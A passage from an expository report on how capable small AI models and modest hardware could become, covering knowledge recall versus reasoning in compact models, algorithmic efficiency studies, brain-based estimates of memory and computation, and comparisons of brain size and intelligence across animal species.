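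Li presents the result as a falsification of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence respond that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, though they also consider the law itself "very suspect". They object that its reference models are tiny and built in-house, that the analysis ignores some obvious alternative explanations, and that developers may simply be using more and more computation to train small models. The last objection matters less here, because even if longer training explains the improvement, the small models are still better and still fit on a home computer.

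### Why skills improved and recall didn't

The two trends are compatible because they concern different uses of the same parameters. Better training can let a model carry out a procedure with fewer parameters, as in the puzzle and arithmetic experiments, but it can't reduce the space needed to store a fact that doesn't follow from others, such as a founding year. General exams like MMLU fall in between because they test some reasoning along with common facts that appear many times in nearly every model's training data.

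Released models probably have room for more facts than they have learned. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 27-billion-parameter model has more than enough room for everything on English Wikipedia, yet released models of that size still miss many of its facts. This weakens Li's argument that the flat trend is evidence that facts can't be compressed. Random facts can't be compressed, but that would explain the trend only if the models were already full.

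A likelier cause is that training text seldom repeats obscure facts, and a model needs many repetitions to learn one. Li's data support this. At least 86% of the models recalled researchers who had created a popular software tool or had their own Wikipedia page, compared with an average of 34% for others with similar numbers of citations. Models also recalled the founding years of academic journals better than those of equally prominent towns. Li suggests that citations keep repeating details of a journal, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of one page.

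Developers have little reason to devote training to such facts when a search engine can supply them. But a developer who cared about one field could repeat its facts as often as needed, as Lin and colleagues did with Wikipedia. The flat trend therefore reflects how developers have trained general models and doesn't limit what a small, specialized model could learn.

A typical compact model of late 2026 thus combines the reasoning of a leading model from about a year earlier with much patchier knowledge.

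### Do efficiency gains reach small models?

One study seems to contradict the rapid progress of compact models. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small transformer, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computation it then needed. All the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to a factor of about 76.

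They attribute most of the missing gain to a few inventions that help more in larger training runs. The most important is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The researchers trained networks of both kinds with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend holds up to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the size of a large training run in 2023, the transformer would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 350, and all the improvements together would reduce it by a factor of about 3,400. At 10^16 operations, the total reduction might be only a factor of 20.

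Small models can still get this benefit, because the study measures the size of the training run, and a compact model can have a very large one. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes nearly 200 times as much computation as the large run in the study's calculation, so compact models from big developers should get the full benefit. People who train models from scratch on a few graphics cards get much less of it. That makes it less likely that a small team could build a powerful system from nothing, though the team could still download one.

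Gundlach and colleagues also got the large figures by extending a trend far beyond the networks they trained. They acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs could shrink the gap. Their study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning training, which accounts for much of small models' improvement since then. They cite an estimate that reasoning training is worth as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training computation, though it makes answers longer.

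When an invention helps more at larger scales, the measured rate of progress depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all against ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at a factor of two. Capability density also depends on a chosen set of reference models, and Xiao and colleagues say that other references would give a different rate. The doubling time of 3.5 months is therefore less certain than the direct comparisons, such as a 27-billion-parameter model matching GPT-5's medium setting.

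Better algorithms may have helped small training runs less than large ones because few people were trying to improve small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build better AI systems, illustrates this with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. With T = 10, raising A from 100 to 1,000 does not change C, because T is still the smaller number. With T = 1,000, the same improvement raises C tenfold. The paper suggests that algorithms may have developed this way because companies kept increasing T and looked for methods that worked at large scale. Under a lasting limit on computation, developers might look for methods that get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A cap on large training runs could then slow progress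 at first but later make powerful models cheaper to train.

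## Estimates from the human brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn almost any kind of mental work, so some researchers use it to estimate how large a computer would have to be to do the same. They argue that the brain holds a finite amount of information and does a finite amount of computation each second, and that a machine with the same abilities doesn't need more of either. They conclude that a computer with the brain's memory and speed would be enough, given the right software.

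Few people dispute the first two premises, but estimates of how much information a brain holds range from a few hundred megabytes to tens of terabytes. A compact model could hold the smaller amount but not the larger. The third premise is open to doubt because neurons and chips work differently, and something neurons do easily may take a lot of computation on a chip.

### One gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used this argument in early 2023 to estimate what it would take to run an AI that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumed that the method for building such an AI had been widely known for three years. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a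 high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected human-level AI to need over 3,000 times as much computation as Byrnes did, even though the AI in their question could be less capable than von Neumann.

Byrnes estimates the brain's computation from its roughly 100 trillion (10^14) synapses. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an average synapse passes on between 0.1 and 1 of them a second. Byrnes counts one arithmetic operation each time a synapse passes on a spike, which gives at most 10^14 operations a second. The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13, which is close enough for an estimate this rough.

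Byrnes considers 10^14 a generous upper limit, because software could carry out the brain's methods directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take far longer. Byrnes also cites the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games with software that imitated the console loosely, but a perfectly faithful imitation later took a PC running at 3,000 megahertz. Byrnes guesses that not having to simulate neurons would cut the computation needed by a factor of 100, but says he has no justification for the number.

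To estimate memory, Byrnes compared people with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB and that it knows about 100 times as much as any person about things such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's store of such knowledge would then take up about 1 GB. He attributed this knowledge to about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB.

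As a check, Byrnes calculated how fast a person would have to learn to collect 10 GB in 25 years, or about 790 million seconds. The person would have to take in 100 bits a second, day and night, without forgetting anything. He thought this rate was, if anything, too high. He also asked what a much larger store could contain, since he believes that AI models that recognize speech, pick out objects in images or control robots each compress to less than a gigabyte.

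The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and can read 10 GB about 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that a system would need to read all its stored information for each thought. A person looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a friend's old drawing until the friend mentions the drawing. This suggests that most memories stay inactive until a related thought brings them up.

In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit on learned information to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks the text of those books would compress to about 3 GB. But Peek also memorized phone books, which compress poorly, and he may have remembered what the pages looked like. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he had already allowed for errors of this size.

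This correction weakens the argument more than Byrnes suggests. No gaming card has 100 GB of memory, so most of the information would have to stay in the PC's ordinary memory or on its disk, which the card reads much more slowly. The system could work at human speed only if most memories really are dormant at any given time. On the other hand, Peek's 9,000 books would take up only about 0.7 GB, at 100,000 words per book and 6 bits per word. Collecting 100 GB in 25 years would mean storing 1,000 bits every second.

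### How much people learn

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated human memory from what people could recall or recognize. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes how Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. They were tested minutes to days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions that could detect even faint memories. Many experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to correct for lucky guesses. Landauer then divided the amount each group remembered by the time it had spent studying.

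People remembered about 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that is somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle considers the figure accurate only to within a factor of ten. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which would raise it, and ignores forgetting after the first few days, which would lower it. When a critic objected in 1988, Landauer titled his reply "An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities".

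In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an adult knows about English by counting the possibilities a learner has to rule out. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. They treated each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions and found that locating it takes about 1 bit per dimension, so the meanings take 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, and a rough sense of how common each word is adds 80,000. Grammar adds only about 700 bits, enough to pick the right structure for 111 varied textbook sentences out of all the possible ones. The total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 MB, with a range from 0.1 to 5 MB.

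The tiny figure for grammar fits the idea that skills take up less room than facts, but it is tiny partly because the method counts the bits needed to choose between sentence structures and leaves out whatever in the brain builds and compares them. Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out several things a fluent speaker knows, such as which words tend to follow one another and how context changes what a sentence conveys.

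A third approach uses the speed at which people take in information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) found that people handle roughly 10 bits a second across many kinds of tasks. A fast typist types about ten characters a second, and each carries about 1 bit because English is predictable. A memory champion memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds. A deck can be in about 2^226 different orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits a second. Reading and recognizing objects are somewhat faster, at up to 50 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 GB in 100 years.

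This rate covers only information that affects a task's outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. People might therefore learn a lot that no such task would reveal, since the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning seems to store very little. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their brains adapted to seeing lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Even if they learned this perfectly, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But a child who spends years watching faces and handling objects may well learn more than a kitten does from stripes. Byrnes's 100 bits a second allows for ten times as much learning as Zheng and Meister's rate.

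Zheng and Meister's evidence makes Byrnes's later figure of 100 GB look too high. They doubt that photographic memory exists, because anyone who had it would easily win memory contests. The record for memorizing binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, or about 5 bits a second. They also discuss an artist who painted a whole city from memory after a 45-minute helicopter flight. If he had correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits a second.

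### What the genome contributes

Whatever people don't learn has to come from their genes. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the units of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome carries about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 GB. Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate of the information in the brain's inborn design, because only a small part of the genome consists of genes and many of those aren't active in the brain.

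The genome resembles a training program more than a trained model. A newborn has the complete genome but can't read, so we can't infer from the genome how much a competent adult has to store. The genome does suggest that the instructions for building a general learner can be short. Byrnes thinks that a small team of programmers could work out the inborn part by trial and error, though nobody has done it yet.

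Genes and experience together supply less than 5 GB by these figures. If they are the brain's only sources of information, it can't contain more than that, apart from random noise. The brain may still need more storage space, because people may store conclusions they have already worked out, as AlphaZero's network does, instead of working them out again. A reader of Byrnes's post similarly argued that preparing information for later use could greatly increase the amount a brain has to store.

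### Why synapse counts are so much larger

Another method is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated the bits per synapse in rats. They used electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, to find places where one neuron connected twice to the same branch of another. Two such synapses have received the same signals, so they should have the same strength, and a synapse's size is a good guide to its strength. In 17 pairs, the two sizes typically varied by only about 8%, while synapse sizes in general varied 60-fold. With that much precision over that range, a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is 4.7 bits.

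If all 100 trillion human synapses are like these, they can store about 59 TB. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a much lower estimate of the brain's raw capacity, 1 to 10 GB, based on 10 to 100 billion neurons. It compares this with the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, which fits on two CDs when compressed. It assumes that people know about as many everyday things missing from the encyclopedia as there are things in it that they don't know.

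The last column of the table shows how many parameters a language model would need to store each amount at 2 bits per parameter, the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts.

| What the estimate covers | Method | Size | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | Possibilities a learner rules out | 1.5 MB | 6 million |
| Lifetime memory | Memory tests, 2 bits a second | A few hundred MB | About 1 billion |
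| Inborn design | All bases in the genome | At most 0.75 GB | 3 billion |
| Raw capacity of the brain | Number of neurons | 1 to 10 GB | 4 to 40 billion |
| Everything learned in 100 years | 10 bits a second without sleep | Under 4 GB | 16 billion |
| Learned information, Byrnes's first limit | Comparison with GPT-3 | 10 GB | 40 billion |
| Learned information, Byrnes's later limit | Allowance for memory savants | 100 GB | 400 billion |
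| Capacity of all synapses | 4.7 bits each | 59 TB | 235 trillion |

Storing 10 GB would take a model with about 40 billion parameters, which is at the upper end of what counts as compact. Even that might not fit in practice, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 8 bits of memory per parameter to store 2 bits of facts, so a 32 GB card could hold at most 8 GB of facts. The smaller estimates fit easily. But if the synapse count were the right measure, even a trillion-parameter model would be more than 200 times too small.

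The estimate from counting synapses is thousands of times larger than most estimates of learned information, partly because it measures what the brain could store, and most of that capacity may be unused. It also assumes that every combination of synapse strengths would produce a working brain. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* adds that an ideal observer who could inspect each synapse would find more information than the network can reliably retrieve through its own signals.

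The brain also has to store some things many times over. A computer vision program can use the same few parameters to detect edges anywhere in an image. The visual cortex consists of a huge number of small patches, each covering a bit of the field of view, and each patch needs its own synapses to detect edges. But the visual cortex is only about 18% of the human cortex, so this can't explain the whole gap.

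Byrnes suspects much of the rest arises because synapses calculate as well as store information. A computer can read a stored number and use it in 1,000 calculations, whereas the brain might need 1,000 synapses to do the same. This alone would account for most of the difference between 59 TB and 10 GB. He also mentions a model in which about ten neighboring synapses must act together to form one working connection.

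Another possibility is that the brain keeps spare copies in case neurons fail. Zheng and Meister found little evidence of this for whole neurons. Many types of neuron in a fruit fly's brain exist in only two copies, one on each side, and a small stroke in a person's visual cortex can destroy sight in part of their field of view. Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes, so the gap is still a reason to be cautious about the small estimates.

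### How much the brain computes

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough estimate of the brain's computation, and drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. Like Byrnes, Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by the rate of spikes, but allowed for up to 10^15 synapses and up to 100 operations per spike. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He also scaled up from AI systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, and briefly considered how much information the brain's parts send to one another.

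His remaining method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Because of this minimum, a 20-watt brain at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned toward low numbers.

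If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations a second, an AI running on an RTX 4090 would think about 12 times more slowly than a person. If it takes 10^17, the AI would be about 1,200 times slower and would need more than three years to do a day's thinking. A twelvefold delay would hardly matter to someone planning an attack over several months, but it could ruin an attack that depended on reacting to defenders in real time. These figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough, since Carlsmith estimated only the arithmetic.

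The same numbers suggest that training could take surprisingly little computation. Byrnes points out that becoming a competent engineer by age 20 takes a person only about 20 times as much computation as a year of engineering work. At 10^14 operations a second, 20 years come to about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Today's models need far more computation for training relative to what they need to run, and Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Regulators who looked only for large training runs would miss an AI that learned as efficiently as a child.

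### Whether compressed memory would be too slow

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, objected that compressing the brain's memory would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. A comment under the published post, apparently also by Cannell, gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can do this in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to compute the color of a single point. A large table of points needs much more space, but looking up a point takes almost no computation. On this view, the brain is more like the table. *Brain Efficiency*, also by Cannell, similarly treats efficiency in energy, space, speed and learning as separate but connected measures.

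Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich made this trade deliberately when he simulated a brain. Storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 TB, more memory than he had, so his program recreated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

The commenter also argues that a graphics card's speed is misleading. The card reaches 10^14 operations a second only when it can use each number many times after reading it from memory. A brain-like network would use most numbers only once per read, so it would have to read about 10^14 bytes a second. The RTX 4090 can read 10^12 bytes a second, so running the network at full speed would take about 100 cards.

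Byrnes replied that if compact storage required so much extra computation, GPT-3 should need much more computation than the brain's language areas do. He estimated that the language areas perform about 3 × 10^12 operations in 0.3 seconds, roughly the length of a thought. Running GPT-3 forward and then backward, as in training, takes about a tenth as many operations. By the commenter's own figures, GPT-3 uses two to three times as much computation as the brain, which both sides would probably consider roughly equal. Neither calculation is good evidence, because nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 achieves as much as one human thought.

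Compact models provide better evidence. A 27-billion-parameter model of late 2026 is far more capable than GPT-3 with less than a sixth of the parameters, and it does correspondingly less computation per token. But these models get their best scores by writing very long chains of reasoning, which is the kind of trade that Cannell describes. The trade seems to be real, but so far the extra time it takes is closer to minutes than to years.

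If Cannell is right about the brain as a whole, a gaming PC wouldn't be enough. Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses and concluded that matching a brain would take about 960 data-center chips, costing around $24 million. Many companies but few individuals could afford that.

### Room for learning

Byrnes made a second correction in 2024, after realizing that he had confused the amount of useful information in a system with its capacity. A model with 100 billion parameters that has trained on a single token has an enormous capacity but almost no useful information. He now thinks that spare capacity helps with learning. A brain may keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would also explain why AI developers often get better results by training a large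 model and distilling it than by training a small one from the start. The developers can discard the unlikely ideas once training is over.

A model that no longer learns might therefore fit on a gaming PC even if training it took much more memory. The objection is stronger for a system that keeps learning as it works, which Byrnes believes human-level AI will have to do. He expects a compact store of its main beliefs to be enough, because he guesses that fewer than 1% of the brain's spikes are involved in tracking unlikely ideas. He gives no support for that figure in his post. A less capable system could avoid the problem by saving notes to disk, though notes are a poor substitute for practice when learning a skill.

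### An algorithm nobody knows

The argument also assumes that the AI has the right software, and nobody knows how the brain's software works. Byrnes considers this the most likely reason that he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Researchers could miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with a much larger system. His 75% applies only after people have learned how to build a von Neumann-level AI, so it doesn't predict when they will. Even if his estimate is right, the first such systems could fill a data center.

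In a published 2021 conversation with fellow AI researcher Ngo, Yudkowsky rejected the method of estimating AI's computing needs from biology. He said that we know a lot about how people and computers use energy, and that the amounts they use are so different that neither helps predict the other. He expected the same of computation once we understand how general intelligence works.

This is a good objection to treating the brain's figures as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the claim that those figures are enough, because that claim requires only that one efficient design exist.

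### Could much less be enough?

The brain is evidence that a certain amount of memory and computation is enough for general intelligence, but not that this much is necessary. People use part of their brains for smell and balance, which an AI doing science wouldn't need, and the human brain evolved almost entirely before science existed. Byrnes thinks that leaving out irrelevant abilities would save only about half the computation. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, mainly compensates for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have.

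Yudkowsky thinks the minimum is far lower. Byrnes quotes him telling Ngo that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers could get AGI to run on a 1995 home computer after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes couldn't find a written justification for either claim.

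A 286 can use at most 16 MB of memory. That is about ten times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for knowledge of English, but a small fraction of Landauer's estimate for everything a person remembers. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to be enough, and that a 286 is too slow to work out the rest as needed. He also cites another writer's objection that the chip is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of live video.

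The 1995 computer is harder to dismiss for lack of memory, because a hard disk of that time could hold several hundred megabytes, about as much as Landauer's estimate. Speed is the greater obstacle. A typical home computer from 1995 could do roughly 10^8 operations a second, a millionth of Byrnes's figure for the brain. If it used methods only as efficient as the brain's, it would need more than 11 days for one second of human thought. Yudkowsky's suggestion therefore requires methods about a million times more efficient than the brain's.

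*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a 2026 forum post, warns that a limit on hardware could allow only unethical AGI, because an ethical AGI probably needs a larger computer and the limit might fall between the two sizes. It agrees with Yudkowsky and Byrnes that a high-end personal computer is probably enough for AGI, but treats the true minimum as a physical constant that people may never be able to determine. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* contrasts hardware limits with nuclear engineering, where specialists can calculate how much uranium is safe to keep in one place. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a computer's memory and speed.

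## Comparisons of brain size and intelligence across species

Estimates from the human brain rest on a single species. Other animals' brains range from a bumblebee's, with about a million neurons, to an elephant's, with 257 billion. If intelligence closely tracked the number of neurons across species, systems with few parts, including small AI models, probably couldn't be very capable. If some small brains can match much larger ones, design matters as well as size, and a better design might let an AI model reach the same capability with far fewer parameters.

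### Evidence that bigger brains do better

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes two simple tests that MacLean and colleagues gave to 567 animals from 36 species in 2014. In the first, an animal learned to take food out of an opaque cylinder by reaching in from the side. The researchers then switched to a transparent cylinder, and an animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. In the second test, the food was always in the same place until the last round, when the researchers moved it while the animal watched. An animal failed if it searched the old place. The best predictor of a species' success was its absolute brain volume, uncorrected for body size. The size of its social groups predicted little.

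Primates show a similar pattern over a wider range of tasks. In *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (2006), the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many earlier studies. They used nine kinds of test, such as mazes and tangled strings, to rank 24 genera, or groups of closely related species, according to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*. Few genera did well on one kind of test and very badly on another, so an overall score made sense. In 2007 the researchers checked how well eight measures of brain size predicted these scores. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex (most of the cortex) both predicted the scores well, while measures that corrected for body size did not.

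Great apes ranked highest and lemurs lowest, which makes this evidence weaker than the number of genera suggests. Great apes have large brains, but they also share long childhoods, skillful hands and many other traits inherited from common ancestors. If one of those traits were the real cause of their success, every great ape would still seem to support the brain size explanation.

Brain weight is also only a rough guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues count neurons by turning brain tissue into an even soup of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that come from neurons and counting samples under a microscope. They found that in most mammals, species with a larger cortex have more sparsely packed neurons, whereas in primates the neurons stay densely packed. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that a human brain has about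 86 billion neurons, compared with 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains and stands out only for its total number of neurons. If so, the number of neurons is an obvious candidate for explaining why people can do things that apes can't.

Birds allow a test with more species. Biologists have counted neurons in 111 species and compared the counts with more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways. Across the 99 species in the main comparison, those with more neurons in the pallium, a part of the forebrain with many of the same functions as our cortex, innovated more. This held after the biologists corrected for body size and for how closely the species are related. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less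 involved in solving problems, predicted innovation less well. But species with more neurons in the pallium also tend to take longer to grow up after hatching, so some of their advantage may come from having more time to learn.

Whole-brain size is a less reliable guide to intelligence. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that innovation and tool use in birds correlate with brain size relative to the body but not with absolute brain size. This is because ostriches, emus and turkeys have large brains but solve problems poorly. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found almost no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 bird species that live outside their native range (r = −0.05, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one).

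### Small brains that keep up

A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400. Yet *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three birds do as well as great apes on the transparent cylinder test.

Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons more tightly than primates do. According to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), the brains of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same weight. Ravens and apes therefore differ much less in number of neurons than in brain weight, but the difference is still large. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a gorilla has about 8 billion in its cortex.

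Chappell (2016) points out in *Bird brains* that larger brains did predict higher scores when researchers compared birds only with other birds. But birds as a group did better for their brain size than primates did. AI models show the same pattern. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, but K2 Horizon 7B scored higher than Gemma 4 31B, an older model from another developer.

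Even smaller brains do well on the cylinder test. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) found that great tits, whose brains have a thousandth the volume of a chimpanzee's, passed 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* found that guppies also perform like mammals and birds on such tests, though their brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean and colleagues' comparison.

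However, the cylinder test is easy because an animal only has to hold back one movement. That takes much less self-control than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. If a guppy can pass, the test probably doesn't measure what makes apes unusual. This equally weakens these counterexamples and MacLean and colleagues' evidence that brain size matters. In one harder test, an animal gets the larger of two pieces of food by choosing the smaller one. None of eight cleaner fish learned to do this, but chimpanzees have failed too.

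Comparisons across a wider range of species also suggest that animals with small brains can be capable. Mouse lemurs have brains about 1/200th the size of monkeys' brains but did equally well on a set of intelligence tests for primates, according to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*. Ravens have 17 times as many neurons in the pallium as pigeons. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017) compared pigeons with crows and apes in five areas of cognition and concluded that the number of neurons poorly predicts how well an animal can perform, though it may predict how quickly the animal learns and how well it adapts a rule to a new situation. If small AI models are similar, longer training could make up for some of their disadvantage on familiar tasks but might help less with unfamiliar ones.

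### Elephants and whales

Some animals have larger brains than people do:

| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | 33 billion | About 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (an earlier count gave 12.8 billion) |
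| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | No count | 37.2 billion (disputed) |

Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, yet they are less able than chimpanzees to use tools or recognize themselves in a mirror, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 97.5% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that the trunk may be one reason the cerebellum has so many neurons, since the trunk contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle fiber and is sensitive to touch. An elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours, which fits the idea that intelligence depends more on the number of neurons in the cortex than on the number in the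 whole brain.

In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined the brains of ten pilot whales and estimated that the neocortex contains 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human number estimated by the same method. They concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex can't explain why people are more intelligent than whales. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* also accepts high counts for pilot whales and killer whales.

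Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, dispute such counts. They used Herculano-Houzel's method on half of a minke whale's brain, cutting the cortex into 148 blocks, and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate. That is about what they would expect of a cow-like mammal with a cortex of that weight (whales are close relatives of hoofed animals). By the same rule, they expect a pilot whale to have only about 3 billion.

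For the older counts, researchers counted neurons in tiny, evenly spread samples of thin brain slices and scaled up. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that the samples were far too small. In the earlier minke study, the researchers counted at most 215 neurons per brain, fewer than one for each spot they examined. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per whale, so each neuron they counted represents almost 190 million in their final estimate.

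A small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Counting 198 randomly placed neurons should give an error of about 7%, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. For the true number to be 3 billion, something must have raised every estimate about tenfold, such as a tendency to sample the densest parts of the cortex. The lower minke count also has weaknesses, because it comes from one animal and the corresponding figure for pilot whales is only a prediction. A good argument for the lower figures is that both methods gave roughly similar numbers for the minke whale's other brain cells, which are more numerous and therefore easier to sample.

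Whichever count of whales' cortical neurons is right, one measure of brain size is not a good guide to intelligence. If pilot whales have 37 billion, an animal can have twice as many cortical neurons as a human without developing science or technology. If whales have about 3 billion, the number of cortical neurons may still be a good guide, but brain weight can't be, because a minke whale's brain weighs twice as much as a human's.

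Biologists have continued to find a link between size and intelligence partly by changing what they measure. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor across MacLean and colleagues' 36 species, brain size relative to the body predicts innovation in birds, and the number of cortical neurons fits elephants. There are good reasons for some of these choices, but with so many measures available, one of them is likely to fit any given set of animals. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that correcting for body size puts capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that even neuron counts are too loosely related to performance to predict what a species can do, especially across distantly related species.

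### Bumblebees and small-brained toolmakers

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box that bees could open only in two steps. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, without a reward, and then push a red tab to uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one.

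The researchers then trained a few bees to open the box. This took about two days per bee and worked only when they put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Next, they paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones for up to 13 hours. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they never received a reward for the first step. All five had watched bees that pushed both tabs in one continuous movement. Five other bees watched a more disjointed method, and none of them succeeded.

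So a brain with a million neurons can learn from others a skill that it apparently can't discover alone. Distillation can similarly give a small AI model skills that training from scratch might never have produced. But the bees' skill is very narrow, and simple learning rules may be enough to explain it. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* reaches that conclusion about pulling a string to get food, another behavior that spreads among bumblebees.

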